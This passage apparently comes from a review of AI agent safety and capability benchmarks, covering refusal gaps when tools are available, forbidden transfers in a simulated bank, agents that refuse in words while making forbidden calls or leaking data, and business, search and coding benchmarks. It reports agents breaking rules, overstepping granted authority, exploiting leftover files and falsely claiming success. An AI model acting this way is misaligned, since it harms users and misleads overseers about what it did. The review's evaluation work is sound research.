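| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
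| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |

The agent instructions made little difference. Refusals fell in all eight models once the harmful tools were visible, and this step accounts for 23% to 62% of the total drop. The order to act accounts for the rest, so wording explains only part of the drop.

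The conditions still differ in how responses were scored. A language model judged the refusals in the first two columns, while in the last two a run counted as compliance only if it contained a call to one of the harmful tools. A model that gave harmful help only in prose would not have counted as complying in those last two columns, so the true drop in refusals may be larger than the table shows. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could, and a model that reasons before acting might refuse more often.

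Both teams looked for an explanation inside the models. While a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The difference between the average activations for harmful and benign requests gives a direction, which Gupta and colleagues call the refusal direction. A prompt's position along it roughly measures how harmful the request is. In four of their five models, this measure was lower when tools were present, and in all five a low value predicted an unsafe tool call fairly well.

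Resetting the reading to its level in chat prevented 13% of unsafe calls for Llama, 20% for Mistral, 24% for Qwen and 34% for Command R. It prevented 90% for Gemma, which had made few unsafe calls to begin with. In most of these cases, the model stopped calling tools. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The direction seems to influence whether a model acts much more than how safely it acts.

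Rodríguez and colleagues cast doubt on part of this explanation. They also found that tools shift the readings, but no more along the harm direction than along random directions. The lower readings in the first study may therefore be a side effect of a very different prompt. In their models, the harmfulness of a request was still easy to read from the activations when tools were present, but the models needed a much higher reading before they refused. Neither study shows which stage of training produces this difference.

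### Words, attempts and effects

An agent can say that it will break a rule, try to break it, or succeed in breaking it. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, built a simulated bank to distinguish these three outcomes. The bank limits each transfer to $1,000 and forbids customers to split larger sums into smaller transfers. The researchers gave the same requests to a model with no tools, an agent whose forbidden transfers went through, and an agent whose forbidden transfers the software blocked. One request was to move $2,000 to another account as an "internal correction".

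| Condition | Words | Attempt | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | Refuses because $2,000 is over the limit | None possible | None |
| Tools, violations allowed | Says it will make two transfers | Two transfers of $1,000 | $2,000 moves, against the rule on splitting |
| Tools, violations blocked | Says it will try the full amount | One transfer of $2,000 | None |

An evaluator who checked only the final balances would pass the blocked run, although the agent tried to break the limit. State-based grading misses such attempts whenever something outside the agent prevents the damage. Checking calls one at a time would also miss the violation, because each $1,000 transfer is within the limit and only the two together break a rule.

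The experiment tested two models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, on five kinds of request, with 50 of each kind in each condition. With tools, Llama broke the rules or tried to on 63% of plain requests, 82% of requests that involved arithmetic, and 85% of requests that described the transfer ambiguously. Mistral never did so on plain requests, but did on 57% of the arithmetic requests and 76% of the ambiguous ones.

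Yu and colleagues contrast these figures with 0% in the condition without tools, but that zero was guaranteed, because a model with no transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer. The model's advice in chat is a fairer baseline. Llama never gave advice that broke the rules, so its behaviour did get much worse with tools. In the paper's results, Mistral's chat replies broke the rules in 18% of arithmetic requests and 18% of emergency requests, although the abstract reports perfect compliance in chat for both models. With tools, Mistral's violation rate rose to 57% for arithmetic and stayed at 18% for emergencies.

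The paper also reports that, on arithmetic requests, Llama attempted violations in 82% of runs and completed them in 41%, and concludes that blocking had hidden about half of the unsafe behaviour. But the 100 runs behind these figures appear to combine 50 in which the software blocked violations with 50 in which it allowed them. If Llama attempted violations in 41 runs of each kind, the totals would be 82 attempts and 41 completed violations. The gap would then come from the decision to block violations in half of the runs, and would not measure how often blocking works in practice.

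The distinction is still useful because the rate of attempts describes the agent, while the rate of effects also depends on whatever protects the system around it. A company that removes a block, or moves the agent to a system without one, should expect the rate of effects to rise toward the rate of attempts.

### Refusing and acting in the same run

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models that were near the frontier in February, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They scored the agent's final message and its tool calls within the same run, with no separate chat condition. They counted a "GAP" when the agent made at least one forbidden call but its final message refused and revealed none of the personal data planted in the environment. This differs from conditioned divergence, which compares two separate runs.

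The 17,420 runs covered six regulated fields, such as pharmaceuticals and education, and about a fifth used permitted requests as controls. With safety reminders in the system prompt, the six models produced 219 GAP cases in about 4,500 runs on forbidden requests, or roughly 5%. The share is much higher among runs that ended in a refusal. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs, but in 211 of them (79.3%) it had already made a forbidden call. The figure for Claude was 7.2%.

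These cases may be less serious than they appear, because the final message comes after the calls. An agent may have looked up the data, recognised the problem and withheld the data. Cartagena and Teixeira reply that the query is itself the violation, because a real database would have received it. That is reasonable for a tool that changes something or sends data to an outsider. But when a tool only reads records, an agent that withholds the data does less harm than one that passes it on, and a benchmark should count the two separately. *Mind the GAP* does this with a second measure, LEAK, which counts runs where the agent made a forbidden call and then revealed personal data. Leaks were far more common than GAP cases for most models. With the neutral prompt, GPT-5.2 leaked data in 46% of runs.

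Large differences between models may also reflect how readily they use tools. With the neutral prompt, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the other models in 21% to 33%, but Claude made no calls at all in 74% of its runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models were safe only 11% to 24% of the time, and Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mainly from avoiding tools. This comparison may be too harsh on Claude, because making no call is often the correct response to a forbidden request, and leaving out those runs removes most of its successes. To distinguish good judgment from a general reluctance to use tools, an evaluator also needs to know how often the agent uses them on permitted requests, as in the comparison of Command R with Llama.

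DeepSeek V3.2's safe rate rose from 21% to 50% when the system prompt encouraged it to use tools, while the other five models' safe rates fell. The encouragement had somehow led DeepSeek V3.2 to make fewer calls. Among runs with at least one call, its safe rate rose only from 14% to 22%.

The researchers also tested whether blocking forbidden calls would discourage agents from attempting them, and found no detectable effect. The design made an effect unlikely, because an agent learned about the block only when the software rejected a call, and by then the run already counted as an attempt. Blocking did reduce data leaks, by 6 to 31 percentage points with the neutral prompt.

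Studies that compare words with actions also depend on reading the words correctly. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) compared the moves agents announced in a poker simulator with the moves they made. When the agent announced its move in a marked field, the two differed in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. When software tried to extract the announced move from ordinary prose, the apparent mismatch was 22% to 26%. *Mind the GAP* detects refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which could introduce similar errors. But a language model used as a second judge agreed with the search 97.1% of the time. Nearly all the disagreements were refusals the search had missed, so the GAP figures are more likely too low than too high.

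*Lumen-bench* (October 2026) comes closest to a replication on newer models. Of the 16,822 cases where a model made a substantive tool call, 8.57% combined a harmful action with a refusal or an ethical objection. In another 86.19%, the model simply complied. The mismatch was concentrated in a few models, making up half of the cases for Llama 4 Scout but about 1% for GPT-4.1. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 made no substantive calls, so the benchmark can't measure a gap for them. They may have refused consistently or failed to use the tools properly.

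None of these experiments included Claude Fable 5.2 or the other leading models of late 2026. The largest gaps come from models that are small, old or both, and the results for Claude in *Mind the GAP* show that the gap can be small. The experiments are good evidence that safety in chat does not guarantee safety with tools, but they are a poor basis for estimating the gap in a current frontier model.

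### When the harness makes little difference

Many agents have harmless tools and never face a forbidden action. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested whether a harness changes a model's answers to standard safety questions. It tested six models on four benchmarks, which measure social bias, truthfulness, flattery (agreeing with the user's stated opinion) and whether a model refuses the right requests. Each model answered directly and in three harnesses, which produced 60,112 scored answers in total.

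Overall, 75.9% of the direct answers were safe. The *ReAct* loop scored 0.8 percentage points lower, as did a harness in which a second copy of the model criticised each answer. Both differences were within the two-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance to treat as negligible.

A third harness, called map-reduce, lowered the score by 7.3 points. It splits a question into parts, has the model answer each one separately and then combines the answers. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice, and splitting the questions usually removed the answer options. When Gringras put the options back, four of five models recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss. Much of the apparent decline in safety therefore came from the format of the test.

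The critic raised average truthfulness scores from 83.5% to 87.6%, and Llama 4 did slightly better in all three harnesses than alone. On the flattery questions, map-reduce raised Llama 4's score by 18.8 points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 16.8. The average change across models was 0.4 points, which on its own would suggest that the harness had no effect.

These results are compatible with the large gaps in the experiments on forbidden actions. The study scored what models said and gave them no opportunity to take harmful actions. Only the *ReAct* harness had tools: a calculator, a notepad and a text search over the question itself. Fewer than a quarter of its runs included a tool call. Rodríguez and colleagues likewise found that agent instructions had little effect until the harmful tools were added. Together, the two studies suggest that running a model in a loop is fairly harmless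 on average, and that the danger comes from what the tools can do.

Tools can also change what a model says by bringing in new text. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave eight open-weight models harmful requests with and without real web pages on the same subject. A judge scored each reply from 1, a safe refusal, to 5, full compliance. The average was 1.80 with no page, 2.47 when the researchers pasted the page into the prompt, and 2.66 when the model fetched the same page with a tool. About three-quarters of the increase therefore came from the text itself, and the rest came from fetching it with a tool.

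Even pages that warned against the harmful act raised the average to 2.25. In one example, a model that had refused to write a bomb threat wrote a detailed one after reading a fire warden's evacuation page that contained no threat to copy. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a relevant page leads the model to use harmful knowledge it already has. Pages on unrelated subjects produced an average of 1.72, slightly safer than no page, which supports this explanation and shows that fetching a page does not by itself make a model's answers more harmful.

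Sending the harmful request in a separate message after the model had fetched the page also helped, and the average fell from 2.66 to 2.44. The researchers propose that a model is less likely to refuse once it has taken a step toward the request.

The effects were weaker in commercial models. Warning pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 points, but raised those of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61. The change in timing made DeepSeek-V3 more harmful instead of less. The experiment scored only written replies, so it shows that tools can make those replies less safe, but not that they lead to harmful actions.

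### Harm as exceeding granted authority

Evaluators who count refusals assume they can tell from a request and a response whether harm occurred. Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that this assumption holds for text but not for actions. Instructions for making a weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them. But a tool call that retrieves a patient's record is routine when the patient's doctor makes it and a breach of privacy when a curious colleague makes the identical call. On their account, harm depends on how the authority an action uses compares with the authority the user has granted.

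They divide safe action into three conditions. For an action a, let auth(a) be the authority it uses and A the authority the user granted.

- Competence: a accomplishes what the user wanted.
- Restraint: auth(a) ⊆ A, meaning that the action uses no authority beyond what the user granted.
- Resistance: a does not carry out a malicious request or an instruction planted by an outsider, for example in a web page.

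They count an action as aligned only if it meets all three. A score based on refusals can't measure restraint. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy one folder, and the agent does so with a tool that has access to the whole account. The agent gets a perfect refusal score because it completed a harmless request, but it used far more authority than it needed. Li and Zhao cite an experiment in which agents used only the authority they needed on fewer than 15% of ordinary requests, with no attacker involved.

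They go on to argue that training can't make a model safe in this sense, because its input never shows what authority the user granted. They recommend that software outside the model check every action against a list of permissions. The argument is too strong as a general claim. In the simulated bank, Llama's instructions included both the limit and the rule against splitting, and it broke them anyway. Better training might correct that kind of failure. Safety reminders also reduced unsafe calls in most of the models that Gupta's and Cartagena's teams tested, so the model's own behaviour can be changed. But where permissions are missing from the prompt, or too complicated to state there, a check outside the model may be the only reliable protection.

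The case for measuring the three conditions separately doesn't depend on that dispute. An agent that refuses everything has perfect restraint and resistance but no competence, and a single safety score would rank it first. *CLAWSBENCH* also found that capability and safety do not rise together, so neither score can replace the other. A benchmark that measures restraint must state what the user has authorised for every task. The rules in *Behavior Beyond Text* do this only crudely, by checking for an approval ticket or a request for protected data. A stricter test would pair each forbidden request with an otherwise identical one from a user who has permission, and give credit only to an agent that declines the first and completes the second.

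## Benchmarks of function calls and business workflows

Evaluators can study forbidden actions with just a list of calls that an agent must not make, but to measure useful work they have to define what the agent should do. Some benchmarks specify which function the model should call and with which arguments. Others specify the records that should exist when the job is finished and let the agent choose the steps.

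### Grading the call

The best-known benchmark of function calls is the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which dates from 2024. A typical task gives the model a request and descriptions of some functions, and a program checks the call the model writes. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, explain that no standard test existed before because it was hard to collect diverse real functions and is hard to decide when a call is valid. For example, a flight-search function might accept both "NYC" and "New York", and a grader that allows only one would reject a working call that used the other.

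The leaderboard has since moved toward testing whole jobs. According to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, agentic tasks such as web search and memory make up 40% of the overall score in the current version, and conversations with several turns make up 30%. The remaining 30% comes from two sets of function calls and a test of whether the model avoids calling irrelevant functions. A model with perfect scores on those three parts and zeros on everything else would score 30 overall, so the overall score is a poor guide to whether a model fills in arguments correctly. In late October 2026, the 56 tracked model variants scored between 7.2 and 77.5.

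In *MCP-AgentBench*, Guo, Xu and colleagues criticise function-calling benchmarks for checking each call against a fixed format but not checking whether the agent completes the job. They offer thin evidence for this, citing usage reports which suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet can outperform GPT-4o on complex tool tasks, although BFCL may rank the two differently. Single runs support the criticism better than these reports do.

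### A valid call that fails and an odd route that works

ThinkingBox is a set of simulated companies that Microsoft researchers and academic collaborators released in August 2026. In one of its tasks, a customer named Maria Rodriguez is seven days late with a $210 insurance payment and asks for more time. The agent finds her account, checks her date of birth and looks up her payment history, which shows two extensions in the past 12 months. That is the limit for a customer of her tier, so the agent should refuse, but it grants a third extension and closes the ticket. Every function it calls is a plausible choice, every argument is well formed, and the software returns no errors.

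In another task, a customer of an online shop asks to join its paid membership scheme. GPT-5.4 looked up the customer's current membership and got an error because the customer had none. It then opened a support ticket, upgraded the account and closed the ticket, and the run passed. A grader that required every call to succeed would have failed the run.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes harmless variations in how an agent completes a hotel task. The agent can read the support ticket before the booking, skip an unnecessary look at the customer's profile, or repeat a search after a temporary error. A test that required one fixed sequence of calls would reject all of these.

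### How state-based grading works

In the hotel task, a guest wants a quiet room. The task shows how a grader can catch a wrong result without checking the steps that led to it.

1. The software loads fixed records. The booking has an empty list of special requests, and the support ticket is open.
2. The agent talks to a simulated guest, who supplies the booking reference only when the agent asks for it. The agent's tools change a private copy of the records.
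3. When the conversation ends, the software collects the final records, including any that the agent changed by mistake.
4. A program computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the database's contents, and compares it with the hash of the expected database, in which the booking lists the request and the ticket is solved.
5. A language model answers one yes-or-no question about the final message: did the agent say that the room is subject to availability?

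The run passes only if every check does. If c_1, ..., c_m are the results of the m checks, each either 1 or 0, the verdict is

V = c_1 × c_2 × ... × c_m

and a single failed check makes V zero.

Comparing the whole database catches side effects that checking only the booking would miss, such as a duplicate ticket or a change to another guest's reservation. However, it requires each task to have exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues added preferences and fallback choices to their *τ-bench* tasks until, as far as they could tell, only one result was permissible. ThinkingBox excludes workflows with several defensible resolutions.

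The method is also weak at checking what the agent says. The grader ignores the final message in 477 of the 507 ThinkingBox tasks, so an agent that does the right work but describes it wrongly still passes.

### From τ-bench to τ³-bench

The original *τ-bench* has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 play the customer by following an instruction hidden from the agent. The simulated customer can't see the agent's tool calls, so the agent has to explain what it has found.

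GPT-4o solved 35.2% of the airline tasks and 61% of the retail tasks. The airline's rules have more exceptions, and GPT-4o seems to have depended on being given those rules. When the researchers removed the rules, its airline score fell by more than 20 points. Its retail score changed much less, because common sense is enough for many retail tasks.

The researchers also read one GPT-4o run for each retail task and classified 36 failures. In a third, the agent called a suitable tool with a wrong argument, such as the wrong item's ID. In a quarter, it made a decision that broke the rules or missed a required procedure. In the rest, it gave the customer wrong information or completed only part of the request. Well-formed arguments that pointed to the wrong record were a bigger problem in this sample than the choice of an unsuitable function.

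Sierra, which maintains the benchmark, released τ²-bench in June 2025. It added a telecom domain of 114 tasks, which *MUA-RL* (2025) describes as letting both the customer and the agent call tools. This resembles technical support, where only the customer can change their phone's settings and the agent has to talk them through it.

Leading models solve nearly all of the telecom tasks. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%. On 114 tasks, a score of 99.3% means an average of less than one failure per run, so the test can no longer separate the best models.

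The third version of Yao and colleagues' benchmark followed in March 2026. Harbor's *sierra-research/tau3-bench* (2026) lists 375 tasks for it in four domains. The new version corrected tasks in the three older domains, many of them after outside audits, so scores from before and after the corrections are not strictly comparable. It also added two harder tests, one for voice agents and one set in a bank.

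In the voice test, simulated callers have accents, interrupt, and phone from noisy places over poor connections. When the test was released, voice agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% under realistic conditions, while text agents that reason before answering reached about 85%. Many failures began with identity checks. If the agent mishears one letter of a confirmation code, it makes a well-formed function call with a wrong value, and the rest of the task fails. Sierra reports that the best voice score rose from 30% for a model from August 2025 to 67% for one from April 2026.

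The banking test gives the agent a library of 698 documents about products and procedures. An average task draws on 18.6 of them and takes 9.5 tool calls, and the agent can learn of some tools only from the documents. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that the best model at launch, GPT-5.2, solved 25.5% of tasks on one attempt and 9.3% on all of four attempts. Giving it the right documents raised the one-attempt rate only to about 40%, so finding the documents was less of an obstacle than following them. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% with about half as many searches per task as GPT-5.2. A common mistake among weaker agents was to do everything required and then add something nobody had requested, such as a fraud dispute when the customer wanted only a replacement card. Such a run fails if it is graded by comparing whole databases.

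More recent scores are higher still. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max ranks first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The benchmark has only about a hundred tasks, so the gap between first and third place amounts to less than one task, and the order of the top three means little. Scores still have plenty of room to improve.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

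ThinkingBox applies the same kind of grading to more companies and many more runs. Its tasks come from an online shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, the internal IT desk of an online bank, and the IT and personnel desk of a consulting firm. Each company has 27 to 38 tools and a rulebook of roughly 900 to 3,700 words. For every attempt, the software starts fresh copies of the tools from the same initial records and shuts them down afterwards, even when many attempts run at the same time. This prevents an agent from benefiting from files left by an earlier run, which Claude did in the case Anthropic's engineers found.

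*One Success Isn't Reliability* reports 20 attempts at every task for each of 18 models. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved all 20 times | Tasks with mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 | 241 | 160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 | 334 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 | 408 |
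| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 453 | 38 | 415 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 scored within a point of each other on a single attempt, but the number of tasks solved on every attempt was more than three times as high for Astra. Astra either always passed or always failed on 378 of the 507 tasks, so a company could learn from a few trials which jobs not to give it. Kimi was that consistent on only 99 tasks. However, Kimi's total of tasks solved at least once was 116 higher than Astra's, which makes Kimi attractive where someone can check each result and try again.

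An agent that passes all 20 attempts at a task may still fail it later. An agent with a true success rate of 86% would pass all 20 about one time in twenty.

The choice of measure also changes which model is the best value. GPT-5.6-sol was the cheapest per successful run, at an estimated 13 cents, compared with 48 cents for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4 was the cheapest when measured by the total cost of all runs divided by the number of tasks solved all 20 times, at $6.80, compared with $9.76 for GPT-5.6-sol and $13.30 for Opus 5.

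Programming skill is a poor predictor of these results. The researchers ran eight of the models on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems. All eight scored between 90.7% and 95.2%, but their scores on the business tasks ranged from 19.3% to 66.5%. Results in one company also don't reliably predict results in another. GPT-5.2 completed 70% of the shop's tasks but 22% of the insurer's.

### Claimed and actual completion

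Some agents report success when they have changed nothing. In one ThinkingBox task, an employee with read-only access to an admin panel asks for write access after a promotion. The agent tried to grant it, and the tool returned an error because he already had an entry for that panel. The agent should have removed the old entry first. Instead, it told him, "I've updated your access accordingly."

*One Success Isn't Reliability* also counts how often a failed run looks finished. Twelve models failed 79,853 of 121,680 runs. In 84.9% of the failures, the agent ended the run with a message that contained no question. In 80.9%, it had also made a call that can change records, and in 67.2%, the last tool result contained no explicit error either.

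Not all of these are false claims, because an agent can end a run by honestly explaining that it can't help. But they show that an evaluator can learn little from whether a run looks finished. The three conditions were met by 53,697 failed runs. Even if all 41,827 successful runs met them too, at least 56% of the runs that looked finished had failed. Weak models raise this figure, since the twelve models together succeeded in only 34% of their runs.

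The paper classifies an average of 79.9% of failures as "tool usage", and 96.4% of Claude Opus 5's. The category covers tool errors, unmet conditions and unsuccessful searches that the agent didn't recover from. These shares probably overstate how often tool errors cause failure, because a program gives each failed run the first label that fits, and "tool usage" is first on the list. If an agent searches without success and later misreads the rules, the run can count as "tool usage" even if the misreading caused the failure. Maria's extension received a different label, "wrong state update", because all the calls in that run worked. This label accounts for 10.3% of failures on average.

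### Choosing among many tools

An agent in a large organisation may have far more tools than one of these companies provides. Guo and colleagues connected agents to 188 tools on 33 real servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking models to tools. Their 600 questions fall into six equal groups. Half the questions involve one server, and half involve several servers whose tools total close to 128, the most that many models accept. Within each half, a question needs one call, several independent calls, or a chain of calls that depend on one another. The table gives results for agents using the *ReAct* loop.

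| Model | One call: one server / several | Independent calls: one server / several | Chain of calls: one server / several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 62% / 66% | 50% / 27% | 57% / 33% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60% / 58% | 52% / 32% | 51% / 39% |
| o3-mini | 56% / 48% | 63% / 50% | 41% / 49% |
| GPT-4o | 47% / 33% | 35% / 13% | 30% / 9% |

The two Claude models' scores barely changed in the first column, where they should have fallen if the main difficulty were selecting the right tool from a long list. Their scores did fall when the models had to combine tools from different servers. GPT-4o did worse with several servers in every column, and o3-mini showed no clear pattern. Each score is based on 100 questions, so differences of less than about 14 points could be due to chance.

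A language model graded the final answers, so the scores don't show whether an agent chose the wrong tool, supplied a bad argument or misread a result. Guo and colleagues also excluded servers that keep records between questions, because resetting them reliably was too difficult. Their benchmark therefore has no case like Maria's extension, where the harm is a changed record.

### Recovering from unreliable tools

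Tools in real companies time out, change without notice and contradict one another. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolBench-X, a benchmark of 1,106 tasks. The researchers built the tasks with working tools, then added faults from which an agent can recover. A program and human reviewers confirmed that each task could still be solved. The last column below averages the scores of the 12 models tested.

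| Fault | Example | How an agent can recover | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output drift | A number comes back inside other text or with added units | Extract the number | 58% |
| Specification drift | A field has a new name that the documentation lacks | Match the new name to the old meaning | 42% |
| Execution failure | A valid call times out | Retry, or use another tool | 33% |
| Cross-source conflict | Two tools return incomplete or inconsistent data | Check both and reconcile them | 32% |
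| Invocation error | Software between the agent and the tool drops an argument | Check the inputs and rebuild the call | 26% |

The best model overall, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 45.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 41.0%. Each fault appears in different tasks, so some of the variation in the last column may come from the tasks rather than the faults. But the faults explain most of the low scores. Five models scored roughly 35 to 50 points higher on a sample of 200 tasks when the tools worked properly.

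After a first error, agents called the same tool again in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, and gave up immediately in fewer than 12%. But models that retried more were not reliably more successful. Repeating a call helps after a timeout but not when a field has been renamed.

To find out whether agents lacked time or understanding, the researchers let them retry the tasks they had failed. Ten more rounds of interaction raised scores by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a short explanation of what was wrong with the tools raised them by 25.5 to 35.5 points. Tian and colleagues conclude that agents mainly fail to diagnose the fault, and the comparison supports this. Both remedies are somewhat artificial, however, because the researchers applied them only after the grader had found that the agent failed. The agent that misinformed the employee about his access was not told that it had failed.

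Better harnesses may help with malformed arguments. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) tested simple baseline agents on faults such as invalid arguments and changed interfaces, with limits on steps, calls and retries. Methods that consult a tool's formal description recovered better from some faults, although overall success stayed low. A formal description can show that an argument is missing or has the wrong type, but it doesn't contain facts about a particular case, such as whether someone has used up their extensions.

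### What simulated companies leave out

ThinkingBox bases its tasks on confidential cases from real support desks but doesn't claim that they represent office work in general. Its companies are very small, and the largest database has 231 rows. An agent that finds the right customer among a few dozen records may not do so among millions.

The simulated customers are also unusually easy to deal with. ThinkingBox's simulated user is told to give short, cooperative answers and keep a fixed goal, so unless the simulator makes an error, it doesn't misremember an order number or change its mind halfway through. The developers also discarded tasks in which the rules supported conflicting outcomes, where an employee would need to use judgment or ask a manager.

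Isolated sessions make runs comparable, but no colleague edits a ticket while the agent is using it, and the agent never faces the consequences of its own mistakes from the previous week. The voice tests include noisy calls, the banking tests include long rulebooks, and ToolBench-X includes broken tools. None combines all three, and the drops in an agent's performance from each could add up.

These omissions suggest that the scores overstate how well the same agents would do in a real company, but other features of the tests tend to make the scores too low. A real company can program its billing software to refuse a third extension and can pass hard cases to a person. Strict grading also fails runs over details that a customer might never notice. In one retail task, a customer asked for an update on a ticket about a missing parcel. The agent found the ticket and described it correctly, and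 the customer was satisfied, but the run failed because the agent did not follow the shop's rule to put the ticket on hold. The pass rate counts this omission the same as granting an insurance extension against the rules.

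## Benchmarks of web search, programming and computer use

Benchmarks of web search, programming and computer use check what the agent has produced by the end of a run, such as a short answer, a repaired program or a changed file. Their designers can't list in advance the calls a good run should contain, because an agent with a search engine, a terminal or a mouse and keyboard can do much more than one in a simulated company, which has a few dozen commands written for one business.

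### Searching for an answer

GAIA, released in November 2023, has 466 questions for a general assistant. Each has one short answer, usually a number, a name or a brief list, and some come with a file such as a spreadsheet or a recording. For one of the easier questions, the agent must find the number of patients listed for a particular clinical trial on the website of the US National Institutes of Health. Harder questions need more steps and more kinds of tool. The agent may use any tools its harness supplies, and a program compares the agent's answer with the stored one.

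In the original GAIA tests, people answered 92% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. Agents have become much better since then, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% on the harder questions in Starace's experiment. However, a GAIA score means little unless the reader knows which harness was used.

OpenAI's BrowseComp, from April 2025, has 1,266 questions that need long searches. The question writers started with a fact and described it through clues that are each vague but together fit only one answer. In one published example, the answer is a paper from a language-processing conference between 2018 and 2023 whose first and fourth authors had been undergraduates at Dartmouth College and the University of Pennsylvania, respectively.

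That conference published thousands of papers in those years, and a search engine can't filter them by where the fourth author studied. An agent has to narrow the list, look up authors one by one and keep track of which papers it has ruled out. Someone who already has the title can confirm it with just the paper and two biographies. More candidates make an answer harder to find, but the work of checking it depends only on the number of clues. The grader only has to compare a short answer with the reference.

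A writer who works backwards from a chosen answer knows that it fits the clues, but hasn't checked every other candidate. If a second paper also fits, the grader will reject it even though it is correct.

GPT-4o with browsing answered about 2% of BrowseComp questions in 2025. R&D World (2026) reports scores of 84.4% for GPT-5.5 and 88.0% for Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, each as a single agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% as a single agent and 88.5% when several agents shared the work. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 90.8% for the later Claude Opus 5 in "agentic search", which probably refers to BrowseComp. Developers have to exclude answers that agents reached by unintended routes. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered one score by 0.24 percentage points after a better detector found three more such answers.

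### Repairing real programs

SWE-bench, also from 2023, measures whether an agent can fix bugs in real software. Each task is based on a problem report that a developer resolved by changing both the program and its tests. The reports come from 12 public Python projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code.

1. The environment holds the repository as it stood just before the developer's fix.
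2. The instruction is the original problem report.
3. The agent reads and edits files and, in most harnesses, can run the program. It doesn't see the tests that came with the fix.
4. The grader adds those hidden tests and runs them. The tests that failed because of the fault must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass.

The grader runs the program instead of comparing code, so an agent can pass with a repair that differs from the original developer's. The tests can still accept a wrong repair, as the Agentic Benchmark Checklist warns, or reject a good one because they require a detail that isn't in the problem report, such as the exact wording of an error message.

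The first version of SWE-bench had about 2,300 tasks, some of which were impossible to solve from the issue report alone. In 2024 OpenAI had professional developers screen a sample for unclear reports and unfair tests. The 500 tasks that passed became SWE-bench Verified, and AI developers then cited scores on it in almost every model release.

The best model solved about 2% of the original tasks in 2023. In June 2026, Claude Mythos 5 solved 95.5% of the Verified tasks, according to R&D World. Mythos Preview, two months older, had scored 93.9%, a difference of eight tasks that could be due to chance.

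SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its standing as a test of leading models. OpenAI stopped reporting it in February 2026, saying that many of the remaining tasks had faulty tests and that models' training data included some of the solutions. Anthropic still reported it in June. If hidden tests reject correct fixes, the last few points may depend on whether a model has memorized the original fix, so a rise from 94% to 96% is weak evidence of better programming. Memorization would be a much less plausible explanation for a rise from 40% to 80%.

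SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI released in 2025, follows the same design with larger repairs that often touch several files. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, some of them private code that models are unlikely to have seen. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* describes agents solving the tasks without help. The harder test spreads the models out more:

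| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 93.9% | 77.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | No score | 58.6% |

Scores on Pro have reached 80%, so it is also running out of room to measure improvement. Newer tests of the same kind of work are harder. *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, from Snorkel AI, collects leaderboards that include SWE-bench CLI, which requires changes to several files at once. The top model on that test, Claude Opus 5.5, solves 16.6% of the tasks. The same model leads with 39.3% on Senior SWE-bench, which is meant to resemble the work of experienced engineers.

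### Working in a terminal

Besides editing code, engineers install programs, start and stop servers and track down missing files, usually by typing commands in a terminal. Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, describes a Terminal-Bench task as a folder that holds an instruction, a container and a test script. The container is a small isolated computer system with its own files and running programs. The instruction states only the goal, so the agent chooses the steps and can type almost any command. When the agent stops, the test script checks the container and passes or fails the run.

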